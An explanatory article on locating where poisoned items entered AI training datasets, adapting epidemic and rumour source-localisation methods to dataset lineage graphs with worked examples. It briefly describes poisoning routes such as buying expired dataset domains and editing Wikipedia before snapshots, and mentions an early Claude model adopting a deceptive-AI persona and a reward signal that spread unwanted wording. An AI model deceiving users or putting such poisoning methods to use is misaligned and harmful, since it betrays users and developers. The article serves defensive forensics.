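# Tracing where poisoned training data entered: can graph source-localisation methods work on dataset lineage?

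## What is being traced, and what counts as its origin?

Data poisoning is the contamination of an AI model's training data in a way that gives the model a behaviour its developers did not want. It is usually pictured as an attack, in which someone plants text on a website, a scraper collects it along with millions of harmless pages, and the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the examples of a phrase that switches off a model's refusals and a coding assistant that suggests insecure code. Accidents can do similar damage. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several allied agencies, third-party data may be inaccurate through error or malice, and the harm can pass to any further models that rely on a compromised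 one. A *poisoned item* is a training example or document, planted or accidental, that gives a model an unwanted behaviour.

Once the behaviour shows, people want to know where the item entered. This is hard to determine because curators make datasets out of other datasets, often over several generations, so an item found in one may have entered through another. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask where an outbreak began, as do people who study rumours. Network scientists have developed a family of mathematical methods for it, called *source localisation*. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods on poisoned datasets, so judging whether they would work there depends partly on evidence from other networks and partly on reasoning.

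### From web page to model

Most of a language model's training data starts as raw web text, collected by a scraper (a program that downloads pages in bulk). Filtering then removes spam, broken pages and known illegal material. Next, deduplication software finds identical or nearly identical documents, for instance by comparing short fingerprints computed from the text, and discards the extra copies. Curators merge what is left with other collections. They may also have a language model rewrite it, for example by turning a textbook passage into questions and answers or making an old maths problem harder. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, report that curators now rarely start from scratch when they build datasets for the later stages of training. When a curator builds one dataset from another, the existing dataset is the *parent* and the new one is the *child*.

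Training also has stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token) across a huge, rough corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, which pushes the model towards outputs with high reward scores.

A poisoned item can come in almost anywhere along this line. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The NSA and its partners call this split-view poisoning, and estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. Two laboratories that download the same dataset in different months can therefore hold different copies, only one of which contains the item. In frontrunning, an attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its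 twice-monthly snapshots, so that nobody has time to revert the change first. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way, and an attack may need only a small share of the data.

Investigators usually see very little of this. NIST points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so no single party sees the whole chain. A planted behaviour may also stay dormant until someone uses the trigger. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) sets out the "poison traceback problem", in which the investigation starts from a single observed misbehaviour. Searching upstream from there takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages that many developers use, runs to millions of gigabytes,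 and commercial developers mostly keep details of their training data private.

Tests can also be wrong. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its 2025 scans of public web data had flagged 1,098,047 possible items of child sexual abuse material, of which human reviewers later confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6 per cent were false alarms. The evidence in a typical case is therefore likely to be a few test results, some of them doubtful, taken far downstream of the original problem.

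### Four meanings of "origin"

Even if the investigation succeeds, it can be unclear what counts as the origin. A harmless example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that had begun to appear in published research. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, looked for its source. It seems to have come from two unrelated mistakes. Scanning software had run together two columns of text in papers from the 1950s, and decades later the term turned up in Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The researchers then fed snippets of the original papers to several language models. GPT-3 completed them with the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. After comparing what they knew of the models' training data, they judged Common Crawl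 the most likely place where models first picked up the term.

The scanning error and the mistranslation are the origin in the sense of *authorship*, while Common Crawl is probably the origin in the sense of the *first dataset* to hold the item. Both answers can be right, and they are useful for different purposes.

Knowing the author makes it possible to act against a person or a website. In the Amazon case, the company removed the material before it trained any model, which solved the training problem but not the child-protection problem. Fallon McNulty, who runs the tip line at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, complained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) that the company's reports included almost nothing about where the material came from. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content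 in AI Training Data* (2026) noted that without this information, police may be unable to find perpetrators or protect victims. Amazon wrote in April that it had given the centre the web addresses it had for the confirmed items.

Occasionally the author is the model's developer. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. This was probably because it had trained on transcripts that Anthropic had published from an experiment on deception. According to the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic began adding machine-readable marker strings to such transcripts when publishing them, so that anyone assembling a later corpus can leave them out. It also trained the model on corrective examples, which removed most, but not all, of the behaviour.

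If the origin is a dataset, its curators can clean or withdraw it and warn everyone who built on it. Cleaning is not always simple, because a keyword filter for the microscopy phrase would also delete articles that expose the error, including Snoswell and colleagues' own.

Sometimes the origin is a processing step rather than an outside dataset or author. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". They compared outputs from reinforcement learning with and without the creature words, and found that a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the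 datasets they audited. The habit then appeared outside that personality too, and the company thinks that reusing model outputs as fine-tuning data helped to spread it. Deleting only the affected examples would have left the reward signal in place to encourage more. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and needed an explicit instruction to limit its use of the creature words.

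Shan and colleagues make a related distinction between whoever supplied the poison and the pipeline weakness through which it entered. A developer can address the first by dropping an unreliable data vendor and the second by securing a breached server.

The last possible origin is the *parent through which a particular model received the item*. This matters most to someone who has to repair a model but can't change anything upstream. For example, Li and colleagues found that the maths dataset Caco-1.3M had inherited 37.95 per cent of the problems in a public test set, Omni-Math, from datasets it drew on, though its curators never added the test set themselves. Dropping or filtering those parents would fix the child but not the parents' other children, and the items could come back later by another route.

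A mistake does more harm under some of these meanings than under others. Blaming the wrong parent may waste a cleaning job or a training run, whereas Shan and colleagues worry about falsely accusing people.

Source localisation can answer only some of these questions, because it identifies a node in a network. In a network of datasets, it could find the *entry point*, which is the dataset or processing step at which the item first came in. It could not identify whoever wrote a web page, because that person is not a node in the network.

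### Working backwards

*Source Detection in Complex Networks*, a review of the field by Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026), describes the task as an inverse problem. The forward problem is to predict which nodes will be affected, given a network, a starting node and a rule of spread. The inverse problem is to infer the starting node from the affected nodes, or from the few that were recorded.

Source localisation involves four things. The first is a graph, which for datasets is the *lineage graph*, with datasets as nodes and an arrow from each parent to each child. The second is a *spread model*, the assumed rule by which an affected node affects its neighbours. For datasets, it has to describe how likely an item is to survive steps such as copying and filtering from parent to child. The third is the observations, together with an account of how they arose, including which nodes were tested and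 how often the test is wrong. The fourth is the unknown origin.

If Q stands for the whole set of readings and s for a candidate entry point, the graph and the spread model supply P(Q | s), the probability of getting those readings if the item had entered at s. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(s | Q) ∝ P(Q | s) × P(s)

where P(s) is how plausible s was before any test. A maximum-likelihood method ignores P(s), or treats it as equal for all candidates, and picks the s with the largest P(Q | s).

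The node where the problem was first detected is not necessarily the origin. Zhan and colleagues stress that the source of an epidemic need not be the first reported case. The gap between the two could easily be wider for datasets, because the first bad dataset on record is only the first one that somebody happened to test.

### Seven datasets

In an invented example, datasets A and B are web scrapes. C derives from A, D merges A and B, E merges C and D, F derives from D, and G derives from B. The arrows in the lineage graph are A→C, A→D, B→D, B→G, C→E, D→E and D→F. Tests find the poisoned item in E and F but not in G. Nobody has tested A, B, C or D, and A, B and D may be too large to search or no longer available.

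Which single entry points could explain both detections? Start from F. Its only parent is D, and the parents of D are A and B, so the item in F must have entered at F, D, A or B. Now take E. Its parents are C and D, whose own parents are again A and B, which leaves E, C, D, A and B. Only A, B and D are on both lists. Working forwards gives the same answer:

| Entry point | Datasets the item could be in | Explains E? | Explains F? |
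|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, C, D, E, F | yes | yes |
| B | B, D, E, F, G | yes | yes |
| C | C, E | yes | no |
| D | D, E, F | yes | yes |
| E | E | yes | no |
| F | F | no | yes |
| G | G | no | no |

So the *candidate set*, the entry points consistent with the observations, is A, B and D. If the origin is D, the item was introduced during the merge itself rather than by either scrape.

The clean reading at G counts against B, but how strongly depends on the spread model. If child datasets always kept everything in their parents and tests never missed, an item in B would have shown up in G, so B could be ruled out. If the builders of G might have filtered the item out, B remains a candidate. There may also be more than one source. Two scrapes of the same web can easily contain the same page, in which case the item entered at both A and B, and a method that assumes a single source can identify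 at most one of them.

If copying and testing were perfect, B would be ruled out, but A and D would remain. An item that entered at either A or D would be detected in E and F but not in G, so an algorithm could choose between them only by relying on prior opinion or picking at random. Zhan and colleagues call a source identifiable only if every pair of candidates gives different probabilities for what the investigator might observe, and A and D do not. Dates do not necessarily help. In the review's example, a monitor sits in the middle of a three-node path and infection takes one unit of time per step, so the monitor records an arrival at time one whichever end the infection started from.

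Blaming C would be a different kind of problem. C cannot explain F, so that answer is wrong, and a better method would avoid the error using the same readings.

Imperfect copying makes the distinction slightly less sharp. Suppose each child keeps the item with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and tests are still reliable. If the item entered at D, it had to reach both E and F, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it entered at A, it had to reach D and then F, and to reach E by at least one of two routes, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.981, or about 0.795. If it entered at B, it had to reach D, E and F but not G, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.073. Starting from equal odds, D is then about 48 per cent likely to be the origin, A 47 and B 4. A maximum-likelihood method would name D and, even with no fault in the method, would be wrong about half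 the time.

Testing C for the item would help far more than another algorithm. C can receive the item from A but not from B or D, so detecting it in C would leave A as the only single entry point that fits the readings. Not finding it would be less decisive, because C might have lost the item. On the same assumptions, the probability that D was the entry point would then rise to about 85 per cent, with A and B at roughly 8 per cent each.

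## How is a source found when every affected node is known?

In the seven-dataset example, investigators had readings for only E, F and G. Much of the early theory of source localisation instead assumes a snapshot that gives the state of every node. The snapshot has no dates, so it doesn't show which node was affected first. Shah and Zaman (2010), in *Rumors in a Network*, posed the problem in this form and proposed an estimator called *rumour centrality*. Its derivation shows what conditions a lineage graph would have to meet before anyone could trust the answer.

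### Counting the orders of infection

Shah and Zaman use the *susceptible-infected model*. A node is susceptible until the rumour reaches it and infected from then on. The rumour starts at one node and can cross any link in either direction. Each crossing takes a random time, drawn independently for every link from the same exponential distribution. With exponential delays, the remaining wait has the same distribution however long the wait has already lasted. So at any moment, all links from infected to susceptible nodes are equally likely to carry the rumour next.

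Suppose the network is an infinite *regular tree*, which has no loops and the same number of links (the degree) at every node. If the degree is 3, the source has three susceptible neighbours, each with a 1/3 chance of being infected next. The newly infected neighbour is no longer a candidate, but it adds two susceptible neighbours of its own, so there are four candidates for the next infection, then five, and so on. Any order of infection therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × ..., with one factor for each node after the source. This probability is the same wherever the rumour started and whichever order it took.

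The snapshot shows n infected nodes, joined in a tree. For a candidate source v, a *permitted order* is a list of these nodes that begins with v and never puts a node ahead of the neighbour through which the rumour had to reach it. Since all permitted orders are equally likely, the probability of the snapshot given v is the number of permitted orders multiplied by a constant. The maximum-likelihood source is then the node with the most permitted orders, and that number is its rumour centrality:

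R(v) = n! / (T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ)

The T values are found by treating v as the root of the tree. Each node's T is the number of nodes in the branch below it, plus the node itself. The n nodes can be listed in n! orders, and an order is permitted if every node comes before all the nodes below it. In a random order, a given node does so with probability 1/T. These events are independent on a tree, so the number of permitted orders is n! divided by the product of all the T values.

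For example, suppose node 1 is linked to nodes 2 and 3, and node 2 is also linked to nodes 4 and 5. With node 1 as the root, the branch sizes are 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so R(1) = 120/15 = 8. With node 2 as the root, they are 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so R(2) = 120/10 = 12. R is 2 for node 3 and 3 for each of nodes 4 and 5. If these five nodes are part of a regular tree and every node was equally likely to be the source beforehand, node 2 is the best guess, with a probability of 12/28, or 43 per cent.

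On a tree, moving from one node to a neighbour multiplies the score by T/(n − T), where n is the number of infected nodes and T is the number in the branch being entered. The score therefore rises whenever that branch holds more than half of the infected nodes, so the highest-scoring node has no such branch. At most two nodes can tie for the highest score. Shah and Zaman use this ratio to score every node in time proportional to n. They also prove that when one node alone has the highest score, it has the smallest total distance to the other infected nodes. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (2023) shows that the highest-scoring node is also what graph theorists call the centroid of the tree.

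### How often is the middle right?

The source often isn't found, even when every assumption holds. On a line, the rumour spreads along two arms that grow independently, and the source is in the middle only if the arms' lengths are equal or differ by one node. Shah and Zaman show that the chance of this falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time since the start.

On a regular tree of degree 3, the chance of finding the source settles at exactly 1/4 as the infection grows. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, explain this with an urn. The source has three branches, and the method finds it if none of them ends up with more than half of the infected nodes. Each branch starts with one susceptible node next to the infection, and each new infection in a branch removes one such node and adds two. For any one branch, this works like an urn that starts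 with one white ball for that branch and two black balls for the others. Each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour, so a colour that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The white share settles at a random value, which is above one half with probability 1/4. Two branches cannot both have more than half, so the chance that one of the three does is 3/4, which leaves a 1/4 chance of a correct answer.

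The figure rises with degree, but only to 1 − ln 2, or about 31 per cent. Rumour centrality is the maximum-likelihood estimator on regular trees, so no other method could do better with the same snapshot unless it had prior reason to suspect certain nodes. When the method is wrong, it tends to pick a node that was infected early. The limiting probability of picking the kth node infected is at most k(k + 1)/2^(k − 1), which is under 0.1 per cent for the twentieth node.

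In a *geometric tree*, the number of nodes at distance r from the source grows like a power of r, which is faster than on a line but much slower than on a regular tree. If the source has at least three branches and they grow at similar enough rates, the chance that the method finds the source tends to 1. Branch sizes then vary little compared with their average, so no branch is likely to contain more than half of the affected nodes.

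Shah and Zaman's later work also covers non-exponential delays and random trees, in which nodes have different numbers of links. For random trees that keep growing, with a source that can have three or more branches, the chance of success stays above zero however far the rumour spreads. This suggests the method is robust, but the chance could still be too small to help someone who needs to identify the source.

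### Uneven degrees and loops

If degrees differ, permitted orders are no longer equally likely, and counting them favours well-connected nodes. Shah and Zaman illustrate this with a hub that has four infected neighbours, each of which has one further, susceptible neighbour. The hub has 24 permitted orders and each infected neighbour has 6, so counting makes the hub four times as likely to be the source as any one neighbour. It is actually twice as likely, because an infected neighbour has only two links, so a rumour that began there had a good chance of going to the hub first.

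Their correction multiplies the count by the probability of one representative order, the *breadth-first* order, in which the rumour reaches nearer nodes before more distant ones. This gives exactly the right ratio in the hub example but is an approximation in general.

Loops make the problem harder because the snapshot no longer determines which links the rumour used. Counting the permitted orders on a general graph is #P-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any problem in that class. Shah and Zaman instead assume that the rumour took a shortest path from the candidate source to every other node. This produces a tree for each candidate, to which they apply the tree formula.

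They tested these approximations by simulating rumours until 400 nodes were infected. On an artificial "small-world" network of 5,000 nodes, in which most links are local and a few are long shortcuts, rumour centrality named the exact source in 16 per cent of runs, against 2 per cent for the node with the smallest total distance. On a map of the US power grid, with 4,941 nodes, the figures were 3 per cent and 0. Picking one of the 400 infected nodes at random would succeed in 0.25 per cent of runs, so rumour centrality clearly beat chance on both networks. The breadth-first correction produced more exact hits on a network of 32,434 nodes from the Internet, which has many hubs, but made large errors more common on the power grid.

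Shah and Zaman emphasise that when the estimate is wrong, it is usually within a few hops of the source. That could be close enough for a health authority deciding where to send a team. But in a lineage graph, a node one hop away is a different dataset, probably with different curators, and cleaning it may leave the entry point untouched.

### The Jordan centre

The best-known alternative to counting is the *Jordan centre*, the node whose distance in hops to the farthest infected node is smallest. It can be far from the rumour centre. Suppose a hub has fifty neighbours plus a chain of six nodes leading away from it, and all 57 nodes are infected. The hub is the rumour centre, since no branch contains close to half of the nodes. The Jordan centre is two or three steps down the chain, because it depends only on the most distant nodes.

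A Jordan centre is a plausible source because the rumour could have spread from it in the least time. If the rumour moves at most one hop per step, a source eight hops from some infected node needs at least eight steps, while a more central source might need only five. In *Source Localization in Networks*, Zhu and Ying (2015) study the *independent cascade model*, in which every newly infected node gets one attempt at infecting each neighbour. They prove that the most probable source on a tree is a Jordan centre if every node is equally likely to be the source beforehand and a longer time since the start is never more probable than a shorter one. If there are two Jordan centres, Zhu and Ying prefer the one whose outermost infected nodes have more onward links. Those nodes may have caught the rumour in the last step, too late to pass it on, which would explain why so many of their neighbours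 are still susceptible.

This model suits datasets better than Shah and Zaman's in one respect, since a curator normally builds a given child dataset once, and the item either gets into it or doesn't. The condition about time is harder to apply, because a lineage graph has no common clock on which every arrow takes one time step, and nothing obvious makes short chains of derivation more probable than long ones.

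Zhu and Ying also show that a complete snapshot can be useless if it is taken too late. They prove that on a large random graph with n nodes and an average of μ links per node, no method can find the source once the rumour has spread for more than about log n / log μ + 2 steps. With a million nodes and an average of a hundred links each, the limit is five steps. By then the rumour has had time to cross the whole network, and the pattern of affected nodes contains almost no information about where it began. If the rumour has spread for less than about two-thirds of that limit, and the graph has enough links, their method finds the source with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows.

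### Real rumours are often lopsided

Nearly all of this evidence comes from theorems or from simulated spreads, in which every link follows the same probabilities. In *Generalized Local Prominence for Source Detection in Real-World Rumor Networks*, Ali, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) instead reconstructed real Twitter rumours about COVID-19 and the 2020 US election. They found that a rumour's source may lie away from the centre of its cascade, which they call "source-skewness". Their algorithm scores accounts by their local prominence instead of assuming that the source is central. It found the source in 73.6 per cent of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 61.5 per cent for the closest competing method. In the election cases, the figures were 61.5 and 52.6 per cent.

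The review by Zhan and colleagues treats this as a limitation of methods that favour central nodes. Suppose someone with forty followers posts a rumour, and one of the forty has two million followers. Almost the whole cascade then lies in one of the starter's branches, so the half-or-less test rejects the starter and points towards the famous account. The same could well happen with datasets. If an obscure scrape feeds into one popular collection, most of the affected datasets will descend from that collection, and a method that looks for the middle will pick it as the source.

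One alternative to fixed rules is to train a neural network on many past spreads with known sources. These *learned localisers* need no explicit spread model, but their training cases must resemble the case being investigated. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Distribution Modeling for Source Localization under Training-Inference Observation Mismatch*, study a common mismatch. Developers can train a localiser on the full step-by-step history of each spread, but an investigator who needs a quick answer may have only a single snapshot. Their method uses the histories during training to learn how to adjust what it infers from a snapshot alone. Across thirteen simulated and real settings, it improved F1, a score that accounts for both missed sources and false accusations, by a relative 3.1 per cent on average.

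The network can also change between training and use. In *PDSL*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested localisers on real cascades from Twitter and the Chinese site Douban, where each cascade has its own network. Most existing methods failed almost completely. One based on the Jordan centre had F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.50, compared with about 0.47 for labelling nobody as a source. Wang and colleagues' own localiser scored between 0.58 and 0.71. It received some timing information that most of the other methods lacked, although the researchers report that it does about as well without it. Neural networks were not generally better than rule-based methods. On one Twitter test, the rule-based method NetSleuth scored 0.56, while two neural networks scored 0.50 and 0.47.

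"Source" has a loose meaning in these tests. Hou and colleagues count the earliest 10 per cent of users in each real cascade as its sources, and Wang and colleagues use either the earliest 10 per cent or the first twenty. A good score therefore shows that a localiser can pick out early participants, which is easier and less useful than finding the user who started the cascade. Localisers also need training cases, which developers would probably have to simulate for poisoned datasets. The simulator would need a rule for how items pass from parent to child, so the localiser would still depend on a spread model, though less visibly.

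### Putting the arrows back

In the seven-dataset example, suppose the poisoned item entered at A. The builders of C filtered it out, but it survived in D, E and F. Someone then tests all seven datasets without error and finds the item only in A, D, E and F.

If the investigator ignores the direction of the arrows, the affected datasets form a small star, with D in the middle and A, E and F attached to it. The two centre-based methods give these results:

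| Dataset | Rumour centrality | Greatest distance to an affected dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24/(4 × 3) = 2 | 2 |
| D | 24/4 = 6 | 1 |
| E | 24/(4 × 3) = 2 | 2 |
| F | 24/(4 × 3) = 2 | 2 |

Both methods wrongly choose D, partly because the filter at C stopped the item from spreading down A's other branch. This left three of the four affected datasets on one side of A.

The breadth-first correction makes the answer worse because it selects F, a dataset from which nobody has built anything. F has only one link, so a rumour that began there would have to spread to D next, whereas one that began at D might spread to B. Allowing for this gives F a score of 2/9 (about 0.22), while D scores at most 0.17 and A at most 0.08.

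Treating dataset lineage like a friendship network can go wrong because a rumour can cross a friendship in either direction, while a poisoned item can only pass from parent to child. No estimator is needed if there is one entry point and the investigator knows every link, its direction, and the true state of every dataset. The entry point is then the only affected dataset without an affected parent. Any other affected dataset must have received the item from a parent that held it. The entry point has no affected parent because every other affected dataset descends from it, and nobody can build a dataset from its own descendants.

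In the example, E and F have the affected parent D, D has the affected parent A, and A has no parents, so A is the source. The rule uses no probabilities, and it would give the same answer if the builders of C had kept the item. It also identifies A rather than D as the source, which no algorithm could do with the three readings in the earlier version of the example. If the item had entered during the merge that produced D, both A and B would have tested clean.

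The rule is still useful without the condition of a single entry point. If the item came in at several places, every affected dataset without an affected parent is an entry point, and the rule misses only datasets that took in the item from outside and also inherited it. Investigators have to test the release of each parent that the child's builders used. If the curators of A have since removed the item, the current release of A will test clean and D will wrongly look like the entry point, so each release needs its own node in the graph.

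The dataset problem is therefore hard when readings or arrows are missing. If A is too large to search, D has no parent known to be affected, but this doesn't prove that the item entered at D, because it could have come from A. Dates can make up for some missing readings, and some estimators use arrival times for this purpose. A missing arrow is harder to notice. If the curators of D never recorded that they had used A, both datasets appear to be affected without having an affected parent, and an investigator with seven correct readings would conclude that the item had entered twice.

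## How is a source found from a few dated observations?

Epidemiologists can rarely test a whole population, but they often know when certain patients fell ill. Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli showed how to use such records to estimate the source in *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks* (2012). Their method needs only a small share of the nodes, called *observers*, to record when the spreading item arrived and which neighbour it came from.

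The investigator knows the network but not when the spread began, and initially treats every node as equally likely to be the source. Once the item reaches a node, it spreads to all of that node's other neighbours, taking a random time to cross each link.

### From dates to a score

The method is simplest on a tree, where only one path joins any two nodes. The investigator first checks which neighbour passed the item to each observer. The source must lie on that neighbour's side of the observer, so the investigator can discard the rest of the tree.

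The dates then help to choose among the remaining candidates. One date alone is not enough, because an early start far away and a late start nearby can produce the same date. The difference between two dates is more informative because the unknown starting time cancels out. Pinto and colleagues therefore choose one observer as a reference and subtract its date from each of the other observers' dates, which gives a list of differences, d.

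Each candidate source s implies a list of expected differences in arrival time, μₛ. If each link takes μ days on average, and s is five links from an observer and two from the reference, that observer should receive the item 3μ days after the reference does.

The real differences will vary around these values. Pinto and colleagues assume that crossing times are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean μ and variance σ² on every link. The variance of a difference is then σ² times the number of links between the observer and the reference. Two differences are correlated if their paths from the reference overlap, and their covariance is σ² times the number of links they share. The matrix Λ holds these variances and covariances. On a tree it is the same for every candidate, and the most likely source is the one with the highest score:

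score(s) = μₛᵀ Λ⁻¹ (d − ½μₛ)

This score comes from the formula for a normal distribution, after dropping the terms that are the same for every candidate. It is highest when the expected differences are close to the observed ones. Λ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences measured over long paths and avoids counting the same late link twice.

For example, take five nodes in a line, with observers at nodes 1 and 5. Each link takes four days on average, with a standard deviation of one day. The item reaches node 5 seven days before it reaches node 1, so with node 1 as the reference, d = −7. Four links separate the observers, so Λ = 4.

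| Candidate | Expected difference (days) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Node 2 | +8 | −22 |
| Node 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 4 | −8 | 6 |

Node 4 is the best guess. The observed dates are about 400 times as probable if the item started there as if it started at node 3 (e⁶ is about 403).

Crossing times need not be exactly normally distributed. If observers are far apart, each date depends on the sum of many crossing times, which is close to normal anyway.

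Loops are a bigger problem, because the item could have taken any of a huge number of routes. Pinto and colleagues assume it took a shortest path to every observer. They build a breadth-first tree from each candidate and calculate the score on it, much as Shah and Zaman did for rumour centrality. The computing time then grows with the cube of the number of nodes, rather than linearly, as it does on a tree.

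Zhan and colleagues point out that this shortcut makes Λ differ between candidates, so some of the dropped terms no longer cancel and the full likelihood is needed. A single tree also tends to predict arrivals that are too late, because the item arrives by whichever route happens to be fastest.

Even knowing the true route wouldn't fully solve this, as O'Connor, Jess and colleagues (2025) show in *Observer-Based Source Localization in Tree Infection Networks via Laplace Transforms*. Suppose a source, an observer and a third node are all linked to one another, and each crossing takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one day. If the item went from the source to the observer and then to the third node, the first crossing took half a day on average, because a slower crossing would have given the item more time to reach the third node directly.

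### How many observers are enough?

Pinto and colleagues simulated spreads on networks of 100 nodes, with an average crossing time four times its standard deviation. They measured what share of the nodes had to be observers for the estimator to name the exact source 90 per cent of the time:

| Network | Best-connected nodes as observers | Random observers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollonian | 4% | 25% |
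| Barabási–Albert | 18% | 41% |
| Erdős–Rényi, Np = 0.5 | 34% | 49% |
| Erdős–Rényi, Np = 2 | 32% | 44% |

Apollonian and Barabási–Albert networks have a few hubs with many links, and observers at those hubs collect a lot of information. In Erdős–Rényi networks, links are placed at random and each node has about Np of them on average. The 4 per cent figure is therefore a best case, in which the network has hubs and the investigator can observe them.

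Dates can help a lot when the assumptions hold. Shen, Cao and colleagues tested a simpler method in *Locating the source of diffusion in complex networks by time-reversal backward spreading* (2015). For each candidate, they subtract the expected travel time to each observer from the date recorded there. This gives one estimate of the starting time per observer, and candidates rank higher the more closely their estimates agree. With 5 per cent of 1,000 nodes observed, the true source ranked between first and sixth on average, depending on the network and the distribution of delays. The Jordan centre method, which ignores dates, ranked the true source around 500th, about what chance would give.

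Pinto and colleagues also used records from a cholera outbreak in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, in 2000. The nodes were communities along a river system, and the links were the waterways between them. With a random 20 per cent of communities as observers, the estimated source was on average less than four hops from the first community with a reported case. That community may not have been the true source, because reports lag behind infections.

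An estimate that far off would be of little use for datasets. In the lineage graph that Li and colleagues reconstructed, the average depth was 2.92 for maths datasets and 1.05 for general ones, so an error of four hops could exceed the whole distance from a dataset to its earliest known ancestor.

O'Connor and colleagues again used the same 246-node river network and simulated outbreaks that began at its root. With only three random observers, about half of their estimates fell among the five nodes nearest the source. They let the simulated infection travel upstream as well as downstream. If it could only travel downstream, the source would have to be upstream of all three observers, which they thought would make the test trivial. Lineage graphs are also directed. In the seven-dataset example, the arrows alone narrowed the seven candidates to A, B and D, without using any dates.

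### Choosing what to observe

O'Connor and colleagues prove that on a tree, the source must lie in a region next to the first observer the item reaches, where a region is a group of nodes connected to one another without passing through an observer. Only the observers bordering these regions help locate the source, because the item must pass through one of them to reach any other observer, and the extra time from there doesn't depend on where it started. In one of their examples with nine observers, five are enough if the item reaches observer 2 first, and four if it reaches observer 3 first.

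The same logic applies to detections in datasets. If F is known to contain the poisoned item, finding it in a dataset built only from F gives no further information about how it got into F. It is useful only for confirming a doubtful test of F.

*Observer Placement for Source Localization* (Spinelli, Celis and Thiran, 2016) examines how to choose a fixed number of observers in advance. The paper groups together all nodes that, as the source, would produce the same date differences. If crossing times are fixed and every node is equally likely to be the source, the chance of identifying it is the number of groups divided by the number of nodes. With 100 nodes in 60 groups, the chance is 60 per cent. Finding the best set of observers is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large networks in general. Spinelli and colleagues therefore add observers one at a time, choosing the node that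 creates the most new groups.

On three real networks (phone and Bluetooth contacts, online messages, and Californian roads), this method distinguished every node from the others using only 5 to 9 per cent of nodes as observers. This result assumes that the time to cross each link is fixed. If the times vary a lot, errors build up along the path and observers need to be closer together, which changes the best choice of observers.

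Choosing observers after the spread has been detected can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Back to the Source* (2017), the same three researchers start with a few fixed observers. Once one of them detects the spread, they choose each further observer by how much it should narrow the remaining candidates. With the same budget for these extra observers, choosing them this way raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. With no limit on the budget, they could find the source with about 3 per cent of nodes as observers, whereas many fixed designs need more than 30 per cent. A node that the item has not reached also helps, because it rules out sources from which the item should already have arrived.

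It isn't clear how far this generalises. *Sequential metric dimension for random graphs* (2019) notes that nobody yet knows which property of a network determines how much choosing observers one by one reduces the number needed. But the approach suits datasets well, since an investigator can usually choose what to test next, and it doesn't need dates. Testing C in the seven-dataset example is one such observation.

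### Candidates that dates cannot separate

More precise dates would not always help. On Zhan and colleagues' three-node path, the monitor in the middle records the same date whichever end the item starts from. Pinto and colleagues' observers would identify the starting end because they also record which neighbour the item came from.

Shen and colleagues give the general rule when crossing times are fixed and the starting time is unknown. Two candidate sources cannot be told apart if one is farther than the other from every observer by the same amount, which may be zero. For example, a source ten days from every observer that started three days earlier produces the same dates as a source seven days from every observer.

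A node with only one neighbour must therefore be an observer itself, or nobody can distinguish it from that neighbour. In a fully connected network, all nodes but one must be observers. In a lineage graph, a web scrape has only one neighbour if curators have built only one dataset from it. Unless someone can test the scrape, no dates from further downstream will show whether the item was already in the scrape or entered while the curators were processing the scrape.

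Now suppose the detections in E and F have dates. D is one step from both E and F, and A and B are each two steps from both. The expected difference between the dates is therefore zero for all three candidates, so μₛ = 0 and each score is zero. The candidates tie whether E and F appeared on the same day or five years apart.

A full likelihood calculation could separate A slightly from the others, because an item from A can also reach E through C, but B and D would still tie exactly. Every route from B to E or F goes through D, so the time from B to D delays both arrivals equally and cancels when one date is subtracted from the other. D is a *bottleneck*, and dates from below a bottleneck can never separate it from candidates that reach the observers only through it. If the builders of C filtered the item out, A would also tie with B and D.

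To break the tie, the investigator needs another reading, taken at the bottleneck, above it, or on a branch that avoids it. G is on such a branch from B, and C is on one from A.

### What a release date records

The release dates of E and F don't depend on where the poisoned item entered, although the example has so far treated them as if they did. In Pinto and colleagues' model, a rumour that started somewhere else would have reached the observers at different times. But the builders of E would have published it on the same day whether the poisoned item had entered at A, B or D, or had never existed. The gap between two release dates therefore has the same probability under every possible source, so it doesn't help identify the right one.

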